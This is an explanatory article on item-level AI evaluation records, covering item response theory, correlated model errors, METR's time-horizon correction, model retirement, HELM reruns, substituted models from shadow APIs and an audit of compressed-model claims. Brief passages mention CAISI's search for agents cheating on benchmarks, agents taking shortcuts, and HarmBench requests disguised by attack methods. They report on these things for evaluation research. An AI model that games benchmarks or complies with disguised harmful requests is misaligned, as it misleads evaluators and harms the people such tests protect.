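| Discrimination | | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |

Half of these invented models solve each item, but the stronger models do better only on item A. The weaker models do better on item B, and a wrong answer key would be a natural explanation. Results on item C are unrelated to results on the rest of the test.

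Both statistics depend on which models took the test. Item response theory tries to separate the two by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item at the same time. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability *θ* solves an item is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*θ* − *δ*))),

where *δ* is the item's difficulty (here, higher means harder) and *α* its discrimination. Take an item with a difficulty of 1, a weak model with ability 0 and a strong one with ability 2. If *α* is 2, the weak model succeeds 12% of the time and the strong one 88%. If *α* is 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so one answer reveals much less about which model gave it. The method can also compare models that answered different questions, as long as enough items overlap. Two models that each solve half their items get different abilities if one of them had the harder half.

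*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applies the two simpler statistics to records in OpenEval. It uses results from 66 models from before November 2023 on 567 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. It also uses results from 72 models from after June 2024 on 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a later version with more answer options and expert review. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of items with low discrimination, but some remained despite the review. Many of its items were also very easy for current models, which averaged 80% or more on at least 373 of them.

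On 144 MMLU items, the models averaged below 20%, worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The mean discrimination of these items was about zero. Some of the shortfall could be chance, but tempting wrong options, faulty answer keys and extraction errors are also possible explanations. Someone would have to read the items and the outputs to tell which apply.

The team cautions that different models took the two tests, so the difficulty figures aren't comparable and part of the gain in discrimination may come from the models. When the team compared items of similar difficulty, MMLU-Pro still had higher discrimination in all five difficulty bands, significantly so in three. Giving both tests to the same models would be a better check.

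Another problem is that the models are few and related. An expanded sample of 122 models included 27 from Qwen and 21 from OpenAI. Dropping any one developer barely changed the estimates, but the team acknowledges that the models may still not be independent, since different companies may train on much of the same text. The standard error of an item's estimated discrimination averaged about 0.07, so an item with an estimate slightly below zero could easily be an ordinary one.

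Low discrimination isn't sufficient reason to delete an item either. Discrimination was undefined for 22 MMLU-Pro items because every model got the same score on them, and an item that every model solves may still be a worthwhile check on the next model. An item may also test a skill that the rest of the benchmark barely covers. For example, the only chemistry question in a mathematics test might have the lowest discrimination even if the question is sound. Removing such items would make the test look more consistent but narrow what it measures.

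### Items that group by their answers

The team's most striking example comes from bAbI, an old set of simple reasoning tests. Each item in its Task 15 lists facts such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asks what Emily is afraid of. The task is supposed to measure basic deduction, so the choice of animals shouldn't matter.

The team used factor analysis to look for sets of items that the same models tend to get right or wrong, then sorted the items into three clusters.

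| Items whose correct answer is | Wolf | Cat | Mouse | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 6 | 221 | 225 | 0 |
| Second cluster | 326 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Third cluster | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

(These counts add up to 1,021, although the paper's text gives 1,000 items.) The correct answer predicts the cluster almost perfectly. A model that tends to answer "wolf", perhaps because wolves are frightening, will do well on one cluster without deducing anything. If it answered "wolf" every time, it would score about 33%. The team concludes that the scores partly reflect a preference for particular animals, and calls this a potential flaw in the task. Counting how often each model answers "wolf" when the right answer is something else would test this, but it requires the extracted answers.

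The same method gave a more favorable result for MMLU-Pro. The main differences between models seemed to follow types of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation or recall, more than subjects, such as physics and psychology. This evidence is weaker because GPT-5 proposed labels for the reasoning types after reading the items, and people then revised them.

Both analyses raise doubts about treating ability as one number. Batzner and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional item response model to three datasets in Every Eval Ever: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), JudgeBench and Wordle Arena (a word puzzle). They found the Wordle items harder and more varied, and suggested that GPQA may soon stop separating the best models. These conclusions are reasonable for each dataset separately, but a single ability score for science and word puzzles would not show when a model is good at only one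 of them.

### Predicting a score from a few items

If models' results follow regular patterns, a new model may not need to take every test. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested this on WILD, a dataset of results from 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They used 55 of the models to estimate the items' properties and treated the other ten as new, repeating this with 20 random splits. Their item response model assigns each new model a general ability and several narrower ones.

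The program picks each question based on the previous answers. With one ability, the information from an item is *α*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of solving it. An item the model has a 95% chance of solving gives about a fifth as much. With several abilities the calculation is more complicated, but the program still picks questions whose answers would most improve its predictions.

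After 16 items, the method could predict a new model's scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 items, the error was below 6 points. Some items use far more text than others, so Krumdick and colleagues also tried favouring items that give a lot of information per token. This cut the number of tokens needed to reach the 7-point error by about 85%, from 141,000 to 22,000.

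An average error of 6 or 7 points is small enough for screening a new model but far too large to separate models that score 80% and 82%. The main analysis also leaves out models that write long reasoning before they answer, which now matter most, although a preliminary test suggests that the method works for them too. The saving also depends on somebody having already run the full evaluations on the other 55 models. Krumdick and colleagues ran all the evaluations themselves because HELM lacked results for many combinations of model and item, and most of the thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were adaptations of a small set of base models.

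### Whether models make the same mistakes

Developers sometimes ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. This works well if the models fail on different items, but averages can't show whether they do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used item-level data from Hugging Face and HELM to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The HELM questions have three wrong options each, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often, and one closely related pair agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between models with high accuracy, which makes one leading model less useful for checking another.

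*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got an item wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the items, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found much the same for Fermi problems, which ask for rough numerical estimates. Averaging the estimates of 15 models barely reduced the systematic error, whereas it would have cut the error by a factor of almost four if the models' errors were independent. A faulty answer key could produce the same pattern, so the study audited the key and flagged 5.5% of the items, but removing them made little difference. Unlike *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the study found no clear sign that models from the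 same family had more similar errors, perhaps because it tested only small models and measured numerical errors instead of matching answers.

However, two models can choose the same wrong answer without having anything special in common, because one wrong option may be so tempting that nearly every model chooses it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often the other models agree when they get the same question wrong. On some items, a pair that shared wrong answers still agreed less than this baseline. Small samples also make agreement hard to interpret. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of confident errors shared between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but it had only 46 items, and in one comparison only 12 that both models got wrong.

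These findings also complicate the search for wrong answer keys, because models that all contradict a key may share a misconception. An expert still has to decide whether the key is wrong. The analysis requires the models' extracted answers as well as their scores, because two models that both score zero on an item may have given different wrong answers.

### METR's March 2026 correction

Stored scores can also correct a published result when the fault lies in the statistics. METR's time horizon comes from a formula much like the one in item response theory. The chance that a model completes a task that takes people time *t* is

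*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Human time takes the place of the item's difficulty.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalised steep curves, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The penalty made every curve a little too flat. Strong models pass most of the tasks, so their 50% point lies near the long end of the suite, where there are few results to constrain the curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% later and gives a longer horizon. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. METR only had to refit the curves to its stored results, without running the models again.

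METR then tried other ways of analysing the same results, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (after the correction) | About 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, the score falls even though the record improves, because a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner. METR suspects that the drop in the third row shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. Exposure to the public tasks in training could also explain it, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them. METR's confidence intervals already allow for the influence of a few tasks by resampling families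 of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts, and they often extend from half the estimate to double it.

METR links to its raw data and analysis code, so outsiders can do this kind of analysis too. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted an item response model to the run data. The post found that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Four growth curves also fitted the existing results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. In the comments, people who work with METR disputed the post's description of METR's 80% horizon, and the post's author accepted that part of that description was wrong.

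Others have used the published data to show that parts of the test contain few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 fell. METR has since enlarged the suite, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the rest. A field in the run data shows whether each task's length is measured or estimated, so analysts can treat the two kinds separately.

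METR's public data has gaps. *Autonomy frontier tracker*, a personal website built on METR's files, notes that METR can publish a model's headline time horizon before its individual runs. For tasks that several people completed, the data gives their average time but not each person's time, so outsiders can't work out how uncertain the task's length is. METR also keeps about 85% of the tasks private to keep them out of training data. Outsiders can refit the curve to every run in the file, but they can't read most of the tasks to see why a model failed.

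## Old records as evidence about models that are gone or changed

METR could correct its time horizons from stored scores alone, but resolving many doubts about an old result requires running the model again. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in its version name. That model did better on CORE-Bench Hard with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. Anyone who wants to know why can no longer run it on the tasks through Anthropic's own service, so the stored transcripts may be the only evidence available.

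### Why a result may be impossible to repeat

Under its *Model deprecations* policy, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after the retirement date. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers then "lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hopes to offer past models again eventually. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the copies they host, so a model Anthropic has retired may still be available through them, but outside researchers have no say in any of these decisions.

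OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring ordinary models and three months for specialised variants, but it can retire previews with as little as two weeks' notice. It plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026. OpenAI used o3's failures to find faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5 to search agent transcripts. Retirement therefore removes models used for grading and transcript analysis as well as the models under test, and evaluators can re-grade results with the original grader only until it is retired.

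*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) identified 8,931 uses of named models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 41.6% of these uses, the developer had retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 came out after its retirement. The overall share is probably higher now, because the survey counted GPT-4o, which accounts for about 15% of the uses, as having no retirement date. OpenAI has since announced that two dated versions of GPT-4o will shut down in January 2027.

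A study can lose its subjects almost immediately. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested how consistently eight open models described the structure of a prompt, and called all of them through one commercial service. The measurements ended on 11 June 2026. On 15 July the service withdrew four of the eight, and by mid-August ten of the fifteen models named anywhere in the study were gone. (Since these were open models, someone could probably download copies and try again, but the copies would run on different software.)

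Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could still compare them with the annotations in the original prompts. About one in five of the elements that the models presented as copied from a prompt matched no annotation in it. The more consistent of two Mistral models was also the less accurate, so the consistency ranking doesn't show which models are more accurate.

The saved material couldn't support another of the study's claims. An early version had called DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models "structurally inaccessible" through the service. Sarkar later noticed that the test program stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged any slower reply as a connection failure. Slow replies are the most likely explanation, but the log doesn't distinguish them from real connection failures and the models are gone, so Sarkar withdrew the claim and left the cause open.

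A model name may still work but lead to a different model. Wolfrath and colleagues warn that companies can update a model's weights, redirect requests or alter its behaviour through further training without telling users. Sarkar points out that a silent update looks exactly like randomness to someone measuring consistency. Under its official policy, Databricks, which hosts other companies' models, may temporarily send requests for a retired model to the replacement model if the developer gave less than 30 days' notice. An evaluator who ran a test during that time could easily record the new model's answers under the old name.

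Running a test on the recommended replacement model doesn't repeat the old test either. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default, so a test that ran at temperature 0 on an older Claude can't use the same setting on a newer one. *CARE-MH* (2026), a project that brings together several mental-health benchmarks, had to substitute newer models for retired ones. Some of the substitutes used most of their output limit on reasoning and returned incomplete or empty answers, so the team raised the limit, which meant that the new scores came from different models under different settings.

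### Running HELM again

Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so its old results should be easy to reproduce. Batzner and colleagues tested this with Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B on 14 benchmarks from HELM. They ran the benchmarks on their own machines, converted HELM's published records and their own into the Every Eval Ever format, and matched the items by content hash. Then they counted how often the official and new scores on the same item were identical.

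That makes 42 combinations of model and benchmark, of which 39 could be compared. The other three all involved Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same product. On this benchmark, every position number matched but no question did. HELM builds a table of product pairs and samples rows by position, using a fixed random seed so that everyone gets the same sample. But pandas, the software library that builds the table, had changed the order of the rows between versions, so the same seed picked different pairs. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running HELM with the old version, which gave the official sample, and with the new version, which gave the new one. Because HELM had published its prompts, someone could still repeat the test fairly by giving the three models the original 1,000 questions.

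The largest disagreement among the 39 was Pythia's on a test of reasoning with simple facts and rules. The official outputs were empty and scored zero, while the new ones contained text and had low scores above zero. HELM's more detailed files show that Pythia had originally produced text, but every reply began with a line break. The harness was set to end each reply at the first line break, so nothing was left to grade. The official run apparently used Together.ai, a hosting company, whereas Batzner and colleagues ran the model locally with different software.

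The official zero is therefore poor evidence about Pythia's reasoning. In the item-level scores alone, it would have looked like ordinary failure. The converted record shows that the outputs were empty, but not why. The team had to go back to HELM's own files and source code to find the line breaks and the host.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the old and new scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. The settings call for a temperature of 1 and five attempts per question, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability *p* of scoring 1 on an item, two independent runs agree with probability

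*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

where the first term covers two successes and the second two failures. Over many items with different probabilities, the expected agreement is

*p̄*² + (1 − *p̄*)² + 2 Var(*p*),

where *p̄* is the average probability and Var(*p*) is its variance across items. The variance raises agreement because models tend to succeed twice on easy items and fail twice on hard ones.

Batzner and colleagues conclude that random sampling can account for the 92%. It can, but very different patterns of results would produce the same figure. If every item had a 4% chance of success, two runs would agree 92.3% of the time, nearly always because both failed, and only one success in 25 would recur. Agreement would also be 92% if the model always got the same result on 84% of the items and had an even chance on the rest. The records also show that the official run kept one attempt per question,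 although the settings specified five, so the comparison is between one attempt and five. A better test would be to run the new version twice and compare the two runs. If they agreed much more than 92% of the time, something other than chance would have to explain part of the gap.

Smaller disagreements remained on several other benchmarks, mostly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues checked some of them and found that the answers really had changed. They suspect the software that ran the model, but the records lack enough detail about the exact copy of the weights, the numerical precision or the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) to tell which was responsible.

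### Releases made to outlast the model

Some evaluators now save model responses so that they can be used later. Ermilov (2026) tested 72 models on 505 questions in December 2025 for *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*. The harness stores each model's response to each question, and an "analyze-only" mode regenerates the reports from these responses without calling a model. Anthropic retired two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, from its own platforms in February 2026.

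Ermilov counts a reply as wrong if the harness can't find an A, B, C or D in it, and cites debugging these failures as one use for the stored responses. The full text matters for debugging because FormationEval's exported spreadsheet cuts each response off at 500 characters, and a model that reasons at length may not have reached its answer by then. The storage scheme files responses by model name and question number, so if someone corrects a question but keeps its number, the harness could reuse an answer to the old wording.

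Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, avoid that problem by filing each response under the exact request that produced it. Jev is a commercial model that picks from fixed options and gives probabilities instead of writing text. The team specified version jev-1.13.0 in all 346,009 requests. The requests covered 37 datasets and cost less than $10 in total. The team published every response on Zenodo, a public research archive, with a DOI (a permanent identifier).

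The team wants others to use these responses as a fixed reference for tracking later versions of Jev. A researcher who suspects in 2028 that Jev has got worse can send the same requests to the new version and compare the answers item by item, even if the old version is no longer running. However, the team sent each distinct request only once, so the responses don't directly measure how much version 1.13.0 varied from one call to the next, and a few changed answers might be due to chance. Repeating a small sample of the requests would have measured this variation with little extra work.

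### What old outputs can and can't support

The Jev responses also show that old outputs can support new analysis. On a test for unfair clauses in terms of service, Jev gives a probability for each type of clause, and the usual rule flags anything above 50%. When Deußer and colleagues used separate examples to choose different cut-offs, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Anyone with the stored probabilities can try a third rule even after the company has withdrawn the model, much as outsiders re-scored ChatGPT's stored programs.

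Researchers can't use stored outputs to learn how an old model would have responded to a new prompt. They also can't learn how well it would have performed with better elicitation, the work of finding the prompts, tools and scaffold that get the best performance out of a model. For example, a record of Claude Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent doesn't show how the model would have done with a scaffold that someone wrote a year later.

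Archived failures are weaker evidence than archived successes. If a transcript is genuine and the agent took no shortcut, a success proves that the model could do the task under those conditions, while a failure proves only that it didn't do it on that occasion. For a retired model, the records can therefore establish a minimum level of ability but not a maximum, which is a serious limitation if the question is whether the model could have done something dangerous. Neither kind of record is strong evidence about the model now offered under the same name, so an accurate score from 2024 can still be a bad guide for somebody choosing a product today.

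### Did the named model write it?

All of this assumes that the output came from the model named in the record, and often even the evaluator can't be sure that it did. Sarkar requested each model by name and could not check which weights produced the output.

Some API services do seem to substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. It identifies 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. On a medical exam benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's official service and about 37% through each of three shadow services.

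The team also ran a fingerprint test, which sends specially designed questions and compares the replies with those of known models. Of the 24 model endpoints tested at the three services, 11 failed. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching a different model supports the suspicion of a swap but doesn't prove it, and that a service that passes today may switch models tomorrow. They audited only three popular services in depth, so the failure rate can't be extended to the other 14.

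It is harder to identify a model from a file of old outputs alone. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outside auditors usually have to check a model's identity after the fact, with no control over the prompts, the sampling or the logs. They can still study the style of the text, which works well for telling very different models apart. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, cite earlier work in which a classifier identified the source model about 98% of the time. But when they trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a quantized copy (one stored at lower numerical precision to save money), accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance.

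A genuine record can also mislead. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send them to the named model, while sending other queries to a cheaper one. The evaluator's file would then contain authentic outputs from the named model that don't represent what customers get.

Evaluators can attach several kinds of evidence to a record, and each covers only part of the problem.

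| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file | Nobody has altered the file since the hash became public | Whether the contents were true in the first place |
| Timestamp in the record | The time of the run, by the evaluator's own account | Whether the clock was right and the entry honest |
| Provider's request ID | Which call to ask the provider about | Whether the provider kept its log and will answer, and which weights replied |
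| Copy in a permanent archive | The file existed by the date of deposit, and readers can still find it | Who or what produced the contents |

A hash can reliably reveal changes to a file only if a copy of the hash exists somewhere else, because anyone who can edit the file can also replace the hash beside it. Shared repositories that never overwrite an entry help, as does depositing the file with an archive that the evaluator doesn't control.

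Each timestamp needs a label identifying the event it records. Every Eval Ever requires the record's creation time but makes the evaluation time optional. A score copied in 2026 from a 2023 leaderboard may therefore have only a 2026 date, which is useless for working out which version of the model was tested.

A request ID is the only item in the table that points to evidence the evaluator doesn't control. But outsiders have to rely on the provider to look it up, and the provider may have deleted the log or may itself be under suspicion. If the request went through a reseller, the ID may be the reseller's own.

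Records also disappear for reasons other than fraud, such as a service closing. OpenAI's Evals dashboard, where developers could run tests and view the results, is now read-only, and OpenAI plans to close it on 30 November 2026. Results stored only there would be lost unless developers copy them elsewhere first. Four of the 17 shadow services had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote, and there is probably nobody left to ask about requests made through them.

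Better proof would have to come from the provider at the time of the run. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, secure areas of a processor that can certify which software and model are running inside them. An evaluator could store such a certificate with each output, but providers would have to adopt the hardware and accept some loss of performance, and certificates can't be added to existing outputs. A more modest check for those outputs is to compare archives. If two independent groups tested the same version in the same month, and their answers to the same prompts match each other far better than they match other models' answers, it is less likely that one group was served a different model, unless both bought access from the same reseller.

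## Who publishes item-level records, and how much

HELM, a project of Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has published its prompts and outputs since its first release, and several later collections reuse its files. Other organisations publish only a single chart, a few worked examples, or scores without the questions.

### HELM's public files

HELM's first release covered 30 models and 42 scenarios, or tests. Until then, researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised that average to 96.0% by running the tests itself, so one set of files holds comparable prompts and outputs for all 30 models.

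The collection has grown a lot since. Stanford CRFM's *Downloading Raw Results* lists 13 projects in a public storage area, including tests of medical knowledge, image generation and audio. Anyone can download the files with a command-line tool without logging in, but browsing them on Google's site requires a Google account. Most projects are a few hundred gigabytes, but the original, now called Classic, is more than five terabytes. Readers who only want to see a few answers can use the web interface described in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, which shows individual prompts and responses.

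Each run, meaning one model on one test, has its own folder. Stanford CRFM's *crfm-helm* describes five main files. The sizes below come from two folders, one for Gemini Pro on school arithmetic (Stanford CRFM, 2024) and one for DeepSeek-R1 on a red-teaming test (Stanford CRFM, 2025), which uses prompts meant to provoke harmful replies.

| File | Contents | Gemini Pro, arithmetic | DeepSeek-R1, red-teaming |
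|---|---|---|---|
| run_spec.json | The choice of test, prompt format and metrics | 1.8 KB | 1.9 KB |
| scenario.json | A description of the test | 255 bytes | 241 bytes |
| scenario_state.json | Every request to the model and every response | 1.2 MB | 5.3 MB |
| per_instance_stats.json | Scores and other statistics for each item | 287 KB | 5.4 MB |
| stats.json | The same statistics averaged over all items | 20 KB | 19 KB |

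Including a few extra files, the first folder is about 1.8 MB and the second is about 16 MB. The averages make up roughly 1% of the first and 0.1% of the second. The documentation doesn't always describe the folders accurately. It describes scenario.json as the file that specifies the items, but at 255 bytes that file is too small to hold a set of arithmetic problems. They are probably in instances.json, which is 37 KB.

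Readers can use the files to answer questions that HELM's write-ups leave open. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) ranks 22 models by their average score on five tests. Its list of tested models gives the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its ranking gives the October 2024 version. The list and the ranking also give different versions of GPT-4o. HELM includes the model's name in each run's folder name, so a reader should be able to check which version earned the score.

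The ranking is also worth checking, since Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 67.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second with 67.4%. If the two sets of scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about one point, twice the gap. A paired test on the published item-level scores might estimate the gap more precisely.

However, one evaluator's files are often not enough to explain why its scores differ from another's. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, set up a leaderboard for MMLU because developers reported their scores inconsistently. They published every raw prompt and prediction, along with a breakdown by subject. A year later, scores on MMLU-Pro still varied widely with the source. Xu and colleagues list Llama 3.1 70B at 63.9% on HELM, 62.8% on the benchmark's own leaderboard and 47.9% on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Part of the difference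 could come from the model, because HELM used a version that its hosting company had compressed by a proprietary method, or from the prompt or the rule for extracting answers. Anyone trying to explain the 16-point gap between HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard would want both evaluators' outputs for the same questions.

It isn't clear whether HELM removes anything before publication. The download instructions mention no redactions, but there may still be some. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) warns that its transcripts may be offensive because they cover topics such as discrimination and violence, so the team evidently left in at least some unpleasant material. Xu and colleagues print several test questions in full with their answers. One, a WildBench conversation, has a field called "redacted" set to "false", but that field appears to concern the user's message, so it doesn't show whether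 HELM removes anything from the models' replies.

Other researchers have reused the files without running the models. OpenEval converted HELM's records into its own format. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* contains item-level responses from 81 models to 400 harmful requests, all taken from HELM Safety. The lab notes that HELM put each request to the model directly and graded the replies with its own classifier. The original HarmBench disguises the requests with 16 attack methods and uses a different grader. A model that refuses the plain request may well comply with a disguised one, so the two sets of scores aren't interchangeable even though they share a name. Readers can see that the requests were undisguised because HELM published its prompts.

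### How other releases compare

The table below arranges some releases by the most detailed level each one reaches. Each row covers one release, not everything the organisation has published, so records missing from the table may exist elsewhere.

| Release | Most detailed level | Missing | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Full transcripts of all 21,730 attempts | Models beyond the nine in the study | Kapoor and colleagues, 2025 |
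| SWE-bench leaderboard | Logs of submitted runs | Runs that evaluators never submit | CAISI, 2025 |
| HELM | Raw outputs with prompts, settings and item-level scores | Evaluations after 1 June 2026 | Stanford CRFM, 2026 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | Raw outputs and item-level scores | Result files for some tasks, and a stated licence | Singh, 2026 |
| Red Hat AI's compressed models | Item-level outputs for some benchmarks | Outputs for the tasks behind three of its claims | Singh, 2026 |
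| METR's time horizons | Item-level scores for each run | The text of about 85% of the tasks | METR, 2026 |
| CAISI's search for cheating | Rates for each benchmark, with examples | The transcripts it searched | CAISI, 2025 |
| OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified | Percentages, with examples | The 64 runs of o3 on each task | OpenAI, 2026 |
| Meta's blog post on compressed Llama models | A chart | Sample size, baseline and numerical scores | Singh, 2026 |

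Academic groups and public leaderboards publish the most detailed records. Xu and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Writer through the companies' official services and published the outputs. Kapoor and colleagues did the same for agents built on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek models. Readers can therefore see what these models wrote in outside tests, but neither release includes the outputs behind the companies' own reported scores.

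A public archive can also have gaps that users discover only when they combine its files. For the collection of paired comparisons described earlier, Singh matched compressed models with their originals in the Open LLM Leaderboard's archive and in files from Red Hat, and found 2,055 possible comparisons. For 179 of them, no results file existed for the task. In another 36, the two models had answered different sets of items, which readers would not have been able to tell from the average scores on the leaderboard.

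### The audit of compressed models

Singh's August 2026 paper, *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, reports these figures and also audits how companies and researchers support the common claim that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Singh wanted to know whether a reader could check such claims.

Singh searched three groups of sources: papers that introduce compression methods, official model cards (the documentation published with a model) and related blog posts, and documents from vendors of software for running models. A claim qualified if the text or a table caption described the compressed model as equal to the original or only negligibly worse. Singh fixed the groups, the trigger words and the list of claims before computing any results, and audited all 17 claims that qualified. Seven came from method papers, seven from model cards or blogs, and three from vendor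 documents. One was dropped after a full reading showed that its supposed quotation came from a table cell and appeared nowhere in the text.

None of the remaining 16 sources released item-level outputs for the tasks behind its claim. Thirteen released none at all. The other three, all model cards from Red Hat AI, came with item-level outputs for Arena-Hard, HumanEval and the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests, but their claims concerned the first version's tests. In other releases, Red Hat has been more open than most, since its files for compressed Llama 3.1 models supplied 309 of the 1,707 comparisons in the paper's larger collection.

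The sample is narrow because all 16 sources deal with compression and come from three groups that Singh chose. The rule about wording also excluded some similar claims. Among six model cards from one publisher with the same kind of evidence, three made the claim in prose, two only put the scores side by side, and one made it only in a table cell. Two separate language-model sessions extracted the details from each source, and Singh settled their disagreements without a second human reader. Even in a random sample, finding no releases among 16 sources would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%. These sources weren't chosen at random, and Singh says the result doesn't estimate how common release is in the compression literature, let alone in AI research as a whole.

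The audit also doesn't show that any of the claims is false. Five of the sources reported too little for a numerical assessment, or measured something that the method couldn't handle. Two of these, Meta's blog post and the LLM.int8() paper, gave their main evidence only as a chart image. Of the other 11, ten used enough test items to support a claim of equality to within two points. All ten exceeded the required number of items by enough that correcting the formula's overestimate of statistical power, described earlier, wouldn't change the count. The remaining claim was borderline.

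Most of the assessable tests were big enough, but outsiders could not check the results. This matters because the differences at stake are tiny compared with the effects of other choices. In a separate experiment, Singh found that changing the answer-extraction filter moved one model's score on school arithmetic from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the model's output was the same. That change was larger than any effect of compression in the paper. If a developer graded the original model with one filter and the compressed model with another, readers could not tell from the two averages, and the mismatch could easily hide a loss of quality or create a false one.

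Even when item-level records are public, a test may have too few questions to show whether two models perform equally well. For about 70% of the comparisons drawn from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 78% of those from Red Hat, the public records could neither confirm that the two models were within two points of each other nor detect a difference. These figures probably understate how useful the records are, because most of the comparisons cover a single MMLU subject, which may have only a couple of hundred questions. A developer who claims equality on the whole benchmark can combine all 57 subjects.

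### What release costs

Storage is a poor reason not to publish item-level results for questions with short answers. Singh estimates that the outputs for a few thousand items take up a few megabytes, which is consistent with the sizes of HELM's folders. Agent transcripts are much longer. The logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per attempt. At roughly four characters per token, one attempt takes up 460 KB, so four attempts need about as much space as Gemini Pro's entire arithmetic run on HELM. Much of the text in the agent logs is probably repeated conversation history.

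Even so, the logs total only about 10 GB. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost 20 cents a month, while producing them cost about $40,000. HELM Classic's five terabytes would cost about $100 a month at the same price. Commercial hosts may also charge for downloads, so a popular archive can cost more than this. But for most single studies, the cost of disk space can't explain why the files stay private.

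Preparing the files takes more effort. Kapoor and colleagues built their agent harness around an existing logging tool, Weave, but had to find and help fix critical bugs in it. Providers report usage in different ways, so they also had to write a common system for tracking tokens and cost, which then logged every call automatically. A lab with a good harness can therefore add another test's logs to its archive with little extra work, while a small team with its own scripts may have to do weeks of work for one paper.

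Poor documentation shifts work to the people who use the files. In an early version of the audit, Singh rejected 643 comparisons because the files seemed to contain no right-or-wrong scores, and another 132 because the two models seemed to share no items. Singh attributed both problems to how the original evaluators had reported their results. A later check showed that Singh's own program had failed to read most of the files, which were in fact readable, and that the correct counts were 33 and 36. Fixing the program increased the usable data by 44% but did not change the audit's main findings.

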